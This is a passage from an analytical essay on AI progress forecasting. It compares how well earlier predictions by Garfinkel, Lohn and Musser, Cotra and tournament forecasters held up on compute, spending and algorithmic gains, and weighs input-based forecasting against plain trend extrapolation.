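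Garfinkel also pointed out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on how much compute a typical good researcher has, the largest runs are of little use for predicting it. This point resembles the later distinction between training compute and experimental compute.

Lohn and Musser made a similar prediction in a 2022 report for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They thought that compute almost certainly could not keep growing as it had over the previous decade, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Their reasons were the cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of moving data between thousands of processors.

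Lohn and Musser report that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012, which works out to growth of about 5.3x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the estimates for GPT-3 and Grok 4 imply 4.2x. On a log scale, growth after 2020 was therefore 86 to 97 per cent as steep as before. Growth had already slowed from OpenAI's tenfold-a-year trend by 2020, and it slowed little after that.

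Lohn and Musser mainly underestimated how much developers would be willing to spend. After ChatGPT showed that people would pay for language models, companies raised their budgets enormously. The supply of chips was also more flexible than it had seemed. The three obstacles were real, but more spending helped with all of them.

Lohn and Musser were partly right about methods. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and less on sheer compute, and reasoning models did bring large gains without larger initial training runs. But they expected this change because compute would be scarce, and it came while compute was still growing rapidly.

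### Cotra and the tournament forecasters

Cotra made almost the opposite prediction about spending. In 2020, she guessed that the most expensive training run so far, including unpublished ones, had cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected that cost to reach about $1 billion in 2025, which implies growth of 2.6x to 3.5x a year.

Cotra's forecast was very good. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million. If costs kept growing 3.5x a year, the largest run would have passed $1 billion in November 2025. Developers rarely publish these costs, so nobody can confirm the month, but Cotra was much closer than the people who thought developers couldn't afford such runs.

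Cotra's hardware forecast was somewhat cautious. She considered doubling times for price-performance of about 2 to 3.5 years, while Epoch AI's figure for recent improvement, 1.49x a year, implies a doubling time of 1.7 years. She thought her hardware figures were the most likely of all her estimates to be wrong in a way that existing information could reveal, because she hadn't consulted the industry's own forecasts.

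Cotra's largest input error was in algorithmic progress, the input she said she had studied least. She started from evidence such as Hernandez and Brown's estimate that efficiency in image recognition grew 1.7x a year, then assumed slower progress for more general systems. Later estimates for language models are mostly between 2x and 10x a year. Over five years, efficiency grows 14-fold at 1.7x a year and about 240-fold at 3x. That 17-fold difference is far larger than any plausible error in her spending forecast.

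It is too early to judge the part of Cotra's forecast that links compute to capability, because she was forecasting transformative AI and her median date was 2050. In August 2022 she moved that date to 2040. The spending boom hadn't started by then, so it can't have caused the revision.

Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show how much spending assumptions matter in Cotra's model. In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, about AI and other risks. Three of the questions corresponded to inputs in Cotra's model, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, ran the model with the superforecasters' median answers.

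The superforecasters expected less spending on the largest training runs than Cotra did, and more expensive hardware. They also expected faster progress in algorithms, but not enough to make up the difference. The model gives about a 46 per cent chance that the compute for transformative AI will be attainable by 2050 with Cotra's inputs, but only 35 per cent by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs.

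By 2023, a first check against Epoch AI's estimates of hardware prices and training costs showed that some of the tournament's forecasts were already wrong. Hadshar found this striking because the tournament took place two years after Cotra's report and asked about an earlier date. Its participants still did worse than Cotra on spending, though they moved in the right direction on algorithms.

Timing explains some of this. The forecasters made their final updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They could not have known that a chatbot would persuade investors to pay for much larger training runs, though Cotra had expected that kind of growth without knowing the cause. One success among several forecasts doesn't prove that her method was better. She may simply have been more willing to assume that a steep trend would continue.

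### How plain trend extrapolation did

A forecast that extended the capability trend by date would have avoided the argument about affordability, but it would still have been too low because progress sped up in 2024. The table starts from GPT-4's five-minute horizon in March 2023, projects it forward with the seven-month doubling time, and compares the results with METR's original measurements.

| Model | Release | Extrapolated horizon | Measured horizon | Trend behind by |
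|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.3 hours | about 4.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.8 hours | about 9 months |

This forecast is a reconstruction, since METR published its trend only in March 2025 and no one could have made the forecast in 2023. The measurements are also so imprecise that even two hours falls just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

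The ECI gives a similar result. If it had kept rising 8.3 points a year from GPT-4's score of 126, it would have reached 155 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is 12 points above the extrapolation, or about 17 months of progress at that rate.

Training compute grew about as fast after 2024 as before, so the proportional model would also have missed the acceleration and predicted about 155. A forecaster in March 2023 who accepted Lohn and Musser's reasons and assumed that compute growth was about to halve would have done worse. With the slope falling to between 50 and 75 per cent of its old value, the forecast for September 2026 would have been between 140 and 148. Of the error of 19 to 27 points, 12 would have come from unexpected gains in methods and the rest from the wrong assumption about spending.

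In AI Impacts' expert surveys, the expected date for machines that could do every task moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but by 2023 it had moved to 2047. Expected dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents in 2023 had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which probably explains the 13-year change in the main forecast better than any calculations they had made about inputs.

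### When each method should do better

Calendar-time extrapolation assumes that inputs will keep growing at their old rate. An input-based model improves on that only if its user can predict inputs better than "the same as before". If both methods have the right link from inputs to capability, the comparison is simple:

error by calendar time ∝ |actual input growth − old input growth|

error by inputs ∝ |actual input growth − predicted input growth|

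For example, suppose that the ECI is rising 15 points a year and that halving compute growth would leave between 50 and 75 per cent of the slope. One forecaster extends the old trend for three years. Another expects compute growth to halve and uses the middle of the range, 62.5 per cent. Ignoring delays, their errors would be:

| What happens to compute growth | Extending the trend | Expecting a halving |
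|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | None | 17 points too low |
| Halves | 11 to 23 points too high | At most 6 points either way |

Forecasting the halving gives the smaller average error only if the chance of a halving is above about 55 per cent. A plausible argument that data centres will become unaffordable isn't enough to justify a probability that high. Forecasters had such an argument in 2018 and again in 2022, and each time they would have done better to assume that compute growth would continue. Carey and Garfinkel are a partial exception, because the tenfold trend they criticised did end.

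Once budgets have been cut, the input-based forecast should become the better choice, even if the user is unsure how strongly software depends on compute. In the table, it is wrong by at most 6 points when the halving happens. Developers book capacity a year or more ahead, so cancelled orders show in advance that compute will grow more slowly. A forecaster with that information no longer has to guess what investors will do, but a trend line fitted to the old data can't take it into account.

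Neither method has an advantage when capability changes pace but inputs don't, as happened in 2024. A forecaster could only have refitted the line after noticing the faster pace, or made a separate judgement about reinforcement learning. Input-based models can even do harm here, because a user who trusts them may dismiss a real change in the trend as noise.

The record is too small to rank the methods. Carey, Garfinkel, Lohn and Musser, and the tournament forecasters all doubted that spending could keep up, and the boom after ChatGPT upset most of their forecasts at once, so they are closer to one case than to four. Cotra's spending forecast succeeded, but over the same years and because of the same boom. Nagy and colleagues had a similar problem comparing Wright's law with Moore's law, because production had grown so steadily. AI spending rose throughout the years covered here, so input-based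 models have never been tested on the kind of slump they should be best at predicting.
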